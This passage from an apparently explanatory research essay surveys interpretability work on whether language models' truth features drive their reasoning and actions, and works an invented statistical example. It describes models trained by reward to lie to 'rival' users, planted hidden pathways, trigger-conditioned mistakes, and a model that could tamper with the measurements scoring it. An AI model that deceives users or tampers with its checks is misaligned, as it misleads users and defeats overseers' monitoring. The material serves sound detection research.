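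The change in Gemma is content-appropriate, since making a candidate appear to pass the check made the model more likely to adopt it. The failure in Llama is harder to interpret. The direction represents a matching last digit rather than the judgement that 137 is wrong, so treating its effect as recruitment assumes that the model reads the same direction in the checking task. The researchers measured the direction's effect on the final answer but not on the verdict in the checking task, so it may drive neither in Llama. The best direction for reading a property is also often a poor one for steering.

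The two models clearly respond differently to the intervention, but other results from the same study make it less certain that recruitment explains the difference. Llama-3.1-8B shows some recruitment when it is measured by the correlation between the log-odds of the model's verdict and its use of a candidate. Across six models, the size of the steering effect was almost uncorrelated with recruitment as estimated from behaviour (a rank correlation of −0.03), although a more careful measure of steering in five of them raised the correlation to 0.40.

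### The part of the state that can be put into words

Kawada and Kellis also used the Jacobian lens to split the activation at the point of decision into its J-space part and the remainder. They did this on 60 arithmetic problems, in layers 19 to 30 of Llama-3.1-8B and in a band of layers of Qwen3-8B. They then replaced one or both parts with those from a run in which the model had not adopted the candidate.

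| Part exchanged | Llama: adopted | Llama: correct | Qwen: adopted | Qwen: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28 | 3 | 25 | 29 |
| Whole activation | 0 | 28 | 13 | 34 |
| J-space part | 28 | 3 | 25 | 29 |
| Remainder | 0 | 28 | 15 | 33 |
| Random subspace | 28 | 3 | 25 | 29 |

Other answers make up the rest of the 60. In Llama, the remainder, not the J-space, accounts for the whole effect. Changing the number of lens vectors from 5 to 200 changed at most one answer. When the researchers replaced the change in the remainder with a random one of the same size, adoption fell only from 28 to 21, so general damage explains less than half of the effect.

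The result depends on how one divides the activation. Both parts mattered when the division used a sparse autoencoder, which learns its own dictionary of directions. Exchanging the part that the dictionary reconstructed reduced adoption to 7, and exchanging the remainder reduced it to 4. The task may also put the J-space at a disadvantage, since Gurnee and colleagues found that swapping lens vectors worked poorly for numbers, although it changed both reports and multi-step reasoning on other subjects.

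Llama's verdicts on the candidate values make the experiment harder to interpret. Before answering, the model labelled the wrong candidate value correct on 58 of the 60 problems under every swap, so this experiment didn't show it labelling a value wrong and then using it. After answering, it labelled the wrong value correct on 29 problems without a swap, and on none after a swap of the whole activation or the remainder. The simplest explanation is that the model compared the candidate value with the answer it had just written. If so, the later verdict depends on the answer and isn't evidence of what led to it.

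Exchanging the remainder therefore changed the use but not the earlier verdict. This is half of a dissociation, provided that the swapped activations could have affected that verdict at all. The other half would require changing the verdict through the J-space without changing the use, but exchanging the J-space part changed neither the answer nor either verdict. The lens did find words such as "incorrectly" and "instead" in the J-space, but this shows only that someone can read them there, not that the J-space controls the report.

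### Adoption as a second kind of report

One might object that "137" is also a statement by the model. The model reports whether 137 is correct in the checking task and reports the answer in the using task. If it answers "no" in the first and "137" in the second, the two reports are inconsistent, but neither shows what the model would act on.

The objection is largely right about the arithmetic problems. A clearer test would make the model's action depend on the total without asking the model to state it. Suppose that four tickets cost $28 each, the booking fee is $15 and the budget is $130. The correct total is $127, but a calculator reports $137, and the model has to buy the tickets if it can afford them. A model that relies on its own check should place the order, while one that relies on the calculator should not.

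But the objection doesn't help the usual causal test. If both outputs are reports, they may still depend on different features, as reports about one passage did in the language swaps. Steering the answer to "Is this true?" might then change only one of them.

### Use and use for getting things right

Suppose an experimenter has two candidates for a truth feature, the model's check and its tendency to follow the calculator, and chooses the one that the final answer depends on. In Llama, they would choose the tendency to follow the calculator, which is less truthful than the check and leads the model to the wrong answer on these problems. A model's use of a feature is therefore not, by itself, evidence that the feature tracks what is true.

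The effect on success separates the two better. Removing a feature that a model uses to get things right should make it fail more often. But when Kawada and Kellis exchanged the remainder in Llama, the number of correct answers rose from 3 to 28. Whatever they removed strongly influenced the answers, but it wasn't helping the model solve these problems.

The choice of problems matters here, because following a calculator is usually sensible. Let G be a model's accuracy alone, P⁺ its accuracy after seeing a correct candidate and P⁻ its accuracy after seeing a wrong one. A source that is right with probability r helps the model if

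r > (G − P⁻) / (P⁺ − P⁻)

when P⁺ is greater than P⁻. On one group of problems that models could often solve alone, wrong candidates cut accuracy from 76.3% to 22.4%. If correct candidates raised it to 95%, the source would help whenever it was right more than about 74% of the time. The researchers estimated that, with a source that was right 80% of the time, always consulting it would beat never consulting it in all nine models.

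A model that trains with reliable tools could therefore learn to follow them precisely because this gets more answers right. Over all its tasks, the feature that tracks what the source says would then be useful, and removing it would reduce the model's success. To distinguish it from a world-model feature, the experimenter needs disagreement items on which the source is wrong and the model has worked out the right answer for itself. (A model might also follow the source because the prompt tells it to, without believing what the source reports.)

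### A judgement that survives a change of instructions

A verdict can also change because of how the model has to express it. In *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked models to judge whether an answer was correct, whether one statement followed from another, or whether a response was safe. They kept each item the same but changed the instructions, for example by asking "Is the proposed answer incorrect?" or by making "No" mean correct.

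For each item, they subtracted the model's activation under one instruction from its activation under another. The differences mostly lay along a few directions, typically eight, which the researchers call the expression subspace. Finding these directions requires no labels, because the item is the same in both runs. The researchers then took an ordinary truth direction w, which they had fitted with labels, and removed the part of it that lay in the subspace:

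w′ = (I − EEᵀ)w

where the columns of E are the expression directions, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others, and I is the identity matrix. For example, let w = (0.6, 0.8) and let the only expression direction be (0, 1), so that w′ = (0.6, 0). If a correct answer leaves the activation (2, 1) under the ordinary question and (2, −2) under the negated one, its score along w changes from 2.0 to −0.4. Its score along w′ is 1.2 both times.

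Across 14 combinations of models and question sets, the original direction ranked correct answers above incorrect ones 81.5% of the time under the ordinary question. Under the negated question, this fell to 65.0%, while the isolated direction scored 80.2%. For safety, the original direction fell to 48.0%, about chance, while the isolated one reached 89.1%. Halfway through the network, the original direction worked about equally well under both questions. The drop appeared only in later layers, as one would expect if the model judges the item first and then works out how to express the judgement.

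Jang and colleagues also fitted the direction to the model's own answers to the ordinary question instead of the correct labels. They then tested it under the negated question, on items where the model's two verdicts contradicted each other. The isolated direction still predicted the original verdict, with a ranking accuracy of 95.3%. On exam questions, Qwen2.5-7B's two verdicts agreed on only 29% of items, possibly because it often answered the negated question as if the negation weren't there. A model can therefore give a wrong verdict because it fails to express its judgement, even when that judgement can still be read from its internal state.

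But none of these results shows that the model uses the isolated judgement. Jang and colleagues steered with the original direction, before removing the expression subspace, and measured only the verdict. Moving from the strongest steering towards "incorrect" to the strongest towards "correct" raised the share of "correct" verdicts by 9.3 percentage points when the model answered yes or no, and by less when it answered with letters. In the final layer, about half of the original direction's squared length lies in the expression subspace. If the same is true in the earlier layer where they steered, the expression component could have produced some or all of the effect. They leave separate interventions on judgement and expression to future work.

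## How to build a test that compares rival features across consumers

Suppose an experimenter has two candidate features, such as the judgement direction that Jang and colleagues isolated and a rival to it, and wants to know which one the model's reasoning, predictions and actions depend on. A full test would have six steps:

1. Fix the candidates. Choose each one's direction, layer, token position and dose before running any of the main tests.
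2. Collect disagreement items, with equal numbers of true and false claims.
3. Choose consumers whose results a computer or a later event can score, with at least one each for reasoning, prediction and action.
4. Change one candidate while holding the other candidate and the stated answer at fixed values.
5. Make changes of equal size in random directions, and repeat every change on tasks where the claims are irrelevant.
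6. Apply a decision rule written before the results came in.

Step 4 includes blocking the route through any reasoning the model writes out. Researchers have tried most of these steps separately, for other purposes, and their results show what goes wrong when a test leaves one out.

### Why the candidates have to disagree

*The Truth Was Never Gone*, by Dylan Jayabahu, uses a game to show what happens without disagreement items. The system prompt gives a model a secret bit, 0 or 1, and a user asks for it. The model should report the true bit if the user is an ally and the opposite bit if the user is a rival. Each prompt sets a new code for the reply, such as L for 0 and K for 1, so a probe can't succeed by tracking a particular letter.

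On ally trials, the true bit is the same as the answer the game requires, so fitting a probe for either one on these trials gives the same probe. On rival trials, the two are always opposite, so a probe that ranks the trials by the true bit with accuracy a ranks them by the required answer with accuracy 1 − a.

Jayabahu used rewards to train Gemma-2-9B until it lied to rivals every time. In the final layer, a probe trained on ally trials had a ranking accuracy of 0.006 for the true bit on rival trials, where chance is 0.5, so its ranking was almost perfectly backwards. A second probe, trained on ally and rival trials together, scored 1.000 on the same activations. The true bit was therefore still readable, but a researcher who used only the first probe could easily have concluded that the training had made the model hide or lose the truth.

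The second probe had about twice as many training examples, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the disagreement. The prompt also states the bit, and the probe may have read back a copy of it. In another version of the game, the model had to work out the bit by comparing two numbers. In that version, with a Gemma model instructed to lie, the mixed probe did no better than chance up to layer 16 but rose to 1.000 in later layers.

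In a test of truth features, well-known facts correspond to the ally trials and popular mistakes to the rival trials. Checking a probe on more well-known facts wouldn't reveal how it handles popular mistakes. Jayabahu fitted two probes for Llama-3.1-8B on ally trials under different system prompts, and both classified new ally trials perfectly. On the same rival trials, one scored 0.080 and the other 0.986. An experimenter should therefore fit each candidate once and use it unchanged in every condition, because refitting could change what it measures.

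Disagreement items may be rare. If two candidates agree on a share p of all claims, an experimenter who needs n disagreement items has to start with about

N = n / (1 − p)

claims. To find 200 disagreement items, that means 4,000 claims if the candidates agree on 95% of them, and 20,000 if they agree on 99%. If they always agree, no number of claims is enough.

### A good readout can be a poor lever

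Jayabahu also added the mixed probe's direction to the lying model's activations on 1,000 rival trials. Even when the added vector was 1.35 times as long as a typical activation, at most 2 of the 1,000 answers became truthful.

The model had told rivals the truth on none of the trials beforehand, so the rate could only rise, and we would expect it to rise if the model used this direction to represent the bit. A liar who wrongly takes the bit to be 1 tells a rival that it is 0, and so tells the truth by accident. Jayabahu pushed both ways along the direction, and neither push produced more than those two truthful answers. The model's lies evidently did not depend on this direction, at least at that layer, even though the truth could be read from it perfectly.

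The direction from ally trials had a much larger effect on the model's answers than the mixed direction. In a Gemma model that had only instructions to lie, Jayabahu measured how often the model told a rival the truth when the bit was 1. This rate ranged from 36.5% to 52.4% under pushes of different strengths along the mixed direction, and from 16.1% to 92.9% under pushes along the ally direction.

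This doesn't show that the ally direction represents the truth, because each push went the same way on every trial and may only have favoured the answer "1". Reversing the results on half the items, as with the colours of the two shelves, would expose such a bias.

Sadeghi and Becker compared reading and steering. Steering with the best truthfulness probe shifted a model's preference for true answers over false ones only 21% to 64% as much as steering with the difference of means, when both disturbed neutral text equally.

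As a simplified example, suppose that truth adds 2 to the first of two numbers in an activation, while noise adds the same random amount to both. The best probe subtracts the second number from the first, which cancels the noise. But pushing the activation along that probe's direction raises the first number and lowers the second. Truth never changes the second number, so lowering it achieves nothing useful and may give the activation values it would never normally have.

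If an experimenter intervenes effectively on one candidate and poorly on the other, they could easily choose the wrong candidate. Building both interventions the same way, for instance from differences of means, would be fairer. The experimenter can then adjust the strength of each intervention until that candidate's probe gives a reading typical of the opposite value. The probes can also show whether the intervention changed only the intended candidate.

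### Better controls than a single random direction

A push of length 5 may be enormous in one model and trivial in another. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) therefore states the dose as a share c of the activation's own length:

h′ = h + c‖h‖d

where ‖h‖ is the length of the activation and d is the steering direction, scaled to length 1. It also requires more than an effect in the right direction. To claim that a direction stands for Paris as opposed to Tokyo, for example, a researcher has to show that it makes Paris more likely, that the Tokyo direction has the opposite effect, and that random directions have neither.

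Two directions of equal length can disturb a model by different amounts. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) compares real steering directions with three kinds of control: random directions of the same length, directions computed after shuffling the examples' labels, and directions that disturb the model's output on unrelated prompts by the same amount. The real directions moved behaviour by 0.124 on average, while the controls had effects close to zero.

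Comparing a feature only with random directions can make a result look more specific than it is. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) reports tests on two models with vectors that each represent a task. In Llama, the vector for the intended task had an effect of 0.824, while the four comparison directions had effects between −0.316 and 0.085. In Qwen, the intended vector's effect was 0.544, which was larger than a random direction's 0.175 but smaller than the effects of three structured comparison directions, 0.612 to 0.665. A test of truth features should therefore also include structured controls, such as directions for sentiment or grammatical number.

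Steering can also act on the form of an answer instead of its meaning. When the researchers in the same study reassigned the output labels, the models followed the new labels, but the steering effect didn't reverse. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) reports that steering had an average effect of 4.94 standardised units with the original answer code, but zero with the reversed code, after the researchers subtracted the effect of five random directions. This is another reason to vary how the model has to express each result.

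### An invented example with 200 items

The numbers in this example are invented. An experimenter collects claims about what Python functions do, such as "`round` turns 2.5 into 3". The experimenter labels each claim twice, first by running the code to see whether the claim is true, then by surveying programmers to see whether they believe it. Candidate A comes from the first set of labels and candidate B from the second. The experimenter keeps 200 claims on which A has the correct value and B has the popular, mistaken one.

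The model gets four tasks for each claim. In the reasoning task, the claim's truth is an unstated step in a puzzle, as in the example of the parcel and the two shelves. In the prediction task, the model predicts the next line of a program's output. In the action task, it writes a program that has to pass tests. In the report task, it answers the usual question of whether the claim is true. A computer can score all four.

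Changing A to the popular value should lower the success rate of any task that uses A, and changing B to the correct value should raise the success rate of any task that uses B. The experimenter has chosen claims on which the model succeeds roughly 60% of the time across the three tasks, so the rates can rise or fall. If the model already succeeded 95% of the time, correcting B could hardly raise the rate even if the task depended on B.

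The standard error of a success rate p on n items is

√( p(1 − p) / n )

which for p = 0.60 and n = 200 is 0.035, or 3.5 percentage points. The experimenter writes down this rule in advance:

- A task depends on a candidate if changing the candidate moves the success rate in the expected direction by at least 20 points compared with the random change, and the difference is more than twice the sum of the two standard errors.
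- A task has no large dependence on a candidate if the difference is below 20 points even after adding twice the sum of the standard errors.
- Any other result is unclear.
- A candidate wins only if all three consumers depend on it and none has a large dependence on its rival.

The sum of the standard errors is a cautious choice because the standard error of a difference can never be larger than that sum, even if the results are correlated. They may be correlated here, since all the runs use the same items.

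The rule also has two conditions that guard against damage. At least 80% of the results that change must be the ones that the new value implies, such as a program that fails on 2.5 but still works on 3.5. On 200 tasks where the claims are irrelevant, success must stay within 5 points of its usual rate. Suppose that the results meet both conditions. The success rates, in per cent with their standard errors, are:

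| Task | No change | A changed | B changed | Random change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 62 ± 3.4 | 22 ± 2.9 | 64 ± 3.4 | 60 ± 3.5 |
| Prediction | 60 ± 3.5 | 25 ± 3.1 | 61 ± 3.4 | 59 ± 3.5 |
| Action | 58 ± 3.5 | 20 ± 2.8 | 60 ± 3.5 | 57 ± 3.5 |
| Report | 24 ± 3.0 | 23 ± 3.0 | 81 ± 2.8 | 25 ± 3.1 |

Changing A lowers success at reasoning to 22%, 38 points below the rate with the random change. This drop is larger than twice the sum of the standard errors, 2 × (2.9 + 3.5) = 12.8 points, so reasoning depends on A. The drops for prediction and action, 34 and 37 points, are also large enough to show that they depend on A. Changing B raises success at reasoning by only 4 points. Adding 2 × (3.4 + 3.5) = 13.8 gives 17.8 points, which is below 20, so reasoning has no large dependence on B. Prediction and action have no large dependence on B either.

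A wins the comparison, although B controls the report. Correcting B raises the share of right verdicts by 56 percentage points, while changing A hardly affects it, so the usual causal test would have chosen B.

With only 50 items, all the standard errors would double. The large effects of A would still pass, but the small effects of B would become unclear, so the experimenter couldn't declare a winner.

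If success at prediction were 57% instead of 25% after the change to A, the difference from the random change would fall to 2 points, and prediction wouldn't depend much on either candidate. The experimenter could still conclude that reasoning and action depend on A, that the report depends on B, and that none of the three consumers depends much on B. But A would no longer win, and the experimenter shouldn't call it the model's view of the world.

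A two-to-one majority would be a poor reason to overrule this result, since a different choice of tasks could have reversed the majority. The result also doesn't show that prediction depends on a third truth feature. Prediction may use what the model knows about Python without marking any claim as true, or it may read A from an earlier layer than the one the experimenter changed. Testing these explanations requires a further experiment on new items. Searching for a layer where prediction responds and then counting that response in the original test would defeat the purpose of the rule.

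Sadeghi and Becker kept to such a rule. They required a direction to steer at least 10% better than the difference of means, and the best result for truthfulness was 9.6%, so they counted it as a failure. Checking the results as they come in and stopping as soon as one candidate is ahead also makes a false verdict more likely. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, proposes an "anytime-valid" evaluation of causal claims about networks. Statistics of this kind remain valid however often the experimenter checks the results.

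### When the intervention produces an unnatural state

An intervention can give the expected result through a mechanism that the model never normally uses. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found that common intervention methods often push activations outside the range that ordinary inputs produce. Suppose the natural activations for one kind of input fill a circle of radius 1 centred on (0, 0). An experimenter combines the first number from (1, 0) with the second from (0, 1). The result, (1, 1), is 1.41 from the centre, so it lies outside the circle even though both numbers came from natural activations.

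An unnatural activation is harmless if later layers ignore how it differs from natural ones, but harmful if it triggers a hidden pathway that leads to the same answer. Researchers usually can't tell which has happened, because nobody knows the network's real mechanism.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, avoided this problem by planting hidden pathways in four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways never fired on the ordinary test prompts but could fire after an intervention. The researchers could then switch them off to find out which successful interventions had relied on them.

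An activation's distance from natural activations can be a poor guide to which successes are suspicious. In a task about choosing "he" or "she", two standard measures of this distance did worse than chance at picking out the successes that had used a planted pathway. These successes tended to lie closer to natural activations than the genuine ones did.

It worked better to look at what happened afterwards. Liu and Chen repeated each intervention while keeping every later neuron they examined within the range it takes in ordinary runs with the same answer. They then measured how much of the model's preference for that answer disappeared:

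hidden share = (m − m′) / M

where m is the preference after the intervention, m′ is the preference with the neurons held in range, and M is the typical preference in ordinary runs. If m is 3, m′ is 1 and M is 4, the share is 0.5. This measure distinguished false successes from genuine ones with an accuracy of 0.82 to 1.00 when the pathway drove individual neurons out of their usual range. It was much less reliable in the larger models when each neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual, and no method solved that case for every model and task.

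The choice of direction also matters. When Liu and Chen trained a direction to change the pronoun as effectively as possible, 81% to 100% of its successes relied on the planted pathways that drove neurons out of range. In GPT-2, penalising unnatural activity in later layers reduced this share to under 5%. In the four original models, which had no planted pathways, at most 0.8% of successes with standard methods showed signs of the problem, although the check would have missed unusual combinations. An experimenter should therefore prefer simple directions to heavily optimised ones, keep the dose small, and apply the range test to each consumer separately.

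### Backup copies

Removing a feature may have no effect because another part of the network takes over. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied how GPT-2 completes "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". Three attention heads are mainly responsible for producing "Mary". Removing all three lowered the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" by only 0.28, from 2.57, because eight other heads compensated. Removing those eight heads as well did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate effects.

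A backup head has no effect while the main heads are working, so it looks like an irrelevant head. Gong and colleagues therefore measured how much the effect of removing each head grew once the three main heads were gone. This ranked the known backups above other heads with an accuracy of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best method that looked only at the intact model. When they instead removed three other heads whose removal did similar damage, the accuracy fell to about 0.40, so the backups compensate specifically for the three main heads.

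The same approach could work for truth features. After removing candidate A, the experimenter would look for other truth directions whose effects had grown, then change them together with A. Backup directions are also a problem if the experimenter swaps A's value instead of removing A, because a backup would keep the old value and might partly cancel the change.

The experimenter also needs to check that a removal worked. Jayabahu removed a truth direction and the model's behaviour stayed the same, but a new probe could still read the bit perfectly from what remained. Jayabahu had decided in advance that such a result would not count as evidence about whether the model used the bit. Complete removal also tests only one dose. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) recommends measuring how a direction's effect varies with the dose applied to a component, which can reveal compensation that a single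 removal would hide.

### Entangled candidates and the choice of layer

Step 4 requires changing one candidate while leaving the other alone, which is difficult if their directions are similar. Let a and b be the directions of the two probes, each of length 1, and let c = a · b be their cosine, which is 0 for directions at right angles and 1 for identical ones. The shortest change that moves the reading along a by 1 and leaves the reading along b unchanged is

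(a − cb) / (1 − c²)

and its length is 1/√(1 − c²). As the two directions become more similar, the change has to be larger, and so has more chance of producing an unnatural activation.

Jayabahu measured the cosine between the ally and mixed directions at five layers of the 42-layer Gemma model that had instructions to lie, and also steered the model along both directions. The last column shows how much longer the push has to be than it would be if the two directions were at right angles.

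| Layer | Cosine | Which direction steered better | Length of push needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.996 | Neither | 11.2 |
| 16 | 0.986 | Neither | 6.0 |
| 24 | 0.773 | Ally | 1.6 |
| 32 | 0.603 | Ally | 1.3 |
| 40 | 0.540 | Neither (both had almost no effect) | 1.2 |

At layer 8, the two candidates are practically the same direction, and changing only one would require a push 11 times as long. They are easiest to change separately at layer 40, but neither direction had much effect there, perhaps because so few layers remained to use the change. An experimenter who picked the layer where the candidates were most distinct would have found no consumers.

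Consumers may also use the feature at different layers. If the prediction task uses it at layer 20, a change at layer 32 comes too late to affect the task, while a change at layer 10 may disappear when the network recomputes the feature. To account for this, researchers can try several layers and token positions on a separate set of items, choose one setting for each consumer, and keep those settings for the main test. If the candidates still can't be separated at any layer where either has an effect, researchers can't use the test to choose between them.

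### Practising on models with known features

Nobody knows the right verdict for an ordinary model, so researchers need to check the test on models whose features have known contents. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) provide a useful starting point in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They trained 96 models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" was in the prompt and to make systematic mistakes when it was "Bob". On addition problems, for example, Bob accepts an answer only if its first digit is one too high, so he says that 37 + 15 = 62 is true. Such a model has to work out both what is true and what Bob would say, and a researcher can calculate both for every item.

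Mallen and colleagues scored probes on the items where Alice and Bob disagree. Probes trained only on Alice's contexts usually still predicted the truth in Bob's contexts, especially in the middle layers. Some of the random probes used for comparison also did surprisingly well once the researchers had chosen which end of the direction to call "true".

These experiments tested whether a probe could read the truth, not which later computations used it. To test that, a researcher could add a task with a practical result. For instance, a crate holds 55 bottles, and the model has to decide whether 37 + 15 bottles need a second crate. The true total is 52, so one crate is enough, but by Bob's rule the total is 62 and the model needs two. The researcher could then train three versions of the model, all of which give Bob's answer when asked about a sum:

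| How the model chooses the number of crates | What the test should find |
|---|---|
| From the true total | The verdict depends on Bob's answer and the choice on the truth |
| From Bob's total | Both depend on Bob's answer |
| From its own written verdict | The choice depends on neither feature once the verdict is fixed |

The second and third versions are as important as the first, because a test that always found a world-model feature would be useless. The third version also checks whether the experimenter has blocked the route through the stated answer.

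Training a model to behave in one of these ways doesn't determine how it computes its answers. It might calculate the true sum first and then derive Bob's answer from it, in which case changing the truth feature would also change the verdict. Liu and Chen's method gives more control because they added components whose effects they could switch off. A researcher could similarly plant two small features, connect each to particular tasks, and check whether the test finds those connections. Success with planted features would still be weaker evidence about ordinary models, whose features may be harder to separate.

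In more recent work, Jayabahu's models learned to deceive because lying earned a reward, which is closer to how a dangerous model might learn to do so than training on Bob's answers. *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes training a second persona within the model to reveal hidden knowledge, instead of training an outside decoder. This method could provide another candidate to test.

### Where the test still needs trusted labels

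The test still needs some labels, but fewer. Labels for the human-simulation feature are fairly easy to get, because a survey can show what people believe even if nobody knows whether they are right. Labels for the world-model feature are harder to get, because the experimenter needs some claims that people misjudge but whose truth or falsity is known. A computer can check claims about code and arithmetic, and measurements or later events can settle others.

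Jayabahu's mixed probe needed the same kind of help, since it learned from rival trials with the true bit as a label. Someone monitoring a model that nobody has yet caught lying may have no such labelled trials. Contrast-consistent search doesn't fully solve this, because it needs some labelled examples to decide which end of the direction means "true".

Training a probe on easy questions can partly substitute for training it on hard ones. When Mallen and colleagues trained probes only on Alice's easy questions and tested them on Bob's hard ones, the best method recovered 75% of the gap between following Bob's mistakes and following the truth. But calculating this figure required the right answers to the hard questions.

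Scoring the consumers also requires trustworthy results. A program's tests or a ship's position can replace a human judgement about each claim, provided that the model can't tamper with them. If it can, the test may choose a feature that tracks the measurements rather than the truth, as with the vault's sensors, unless someone independently inspects a sample of cases. A theft that no inspection could detect gives no result to score, so the experimenter has to assume that the feature means the same there as in the cases that someone could check.
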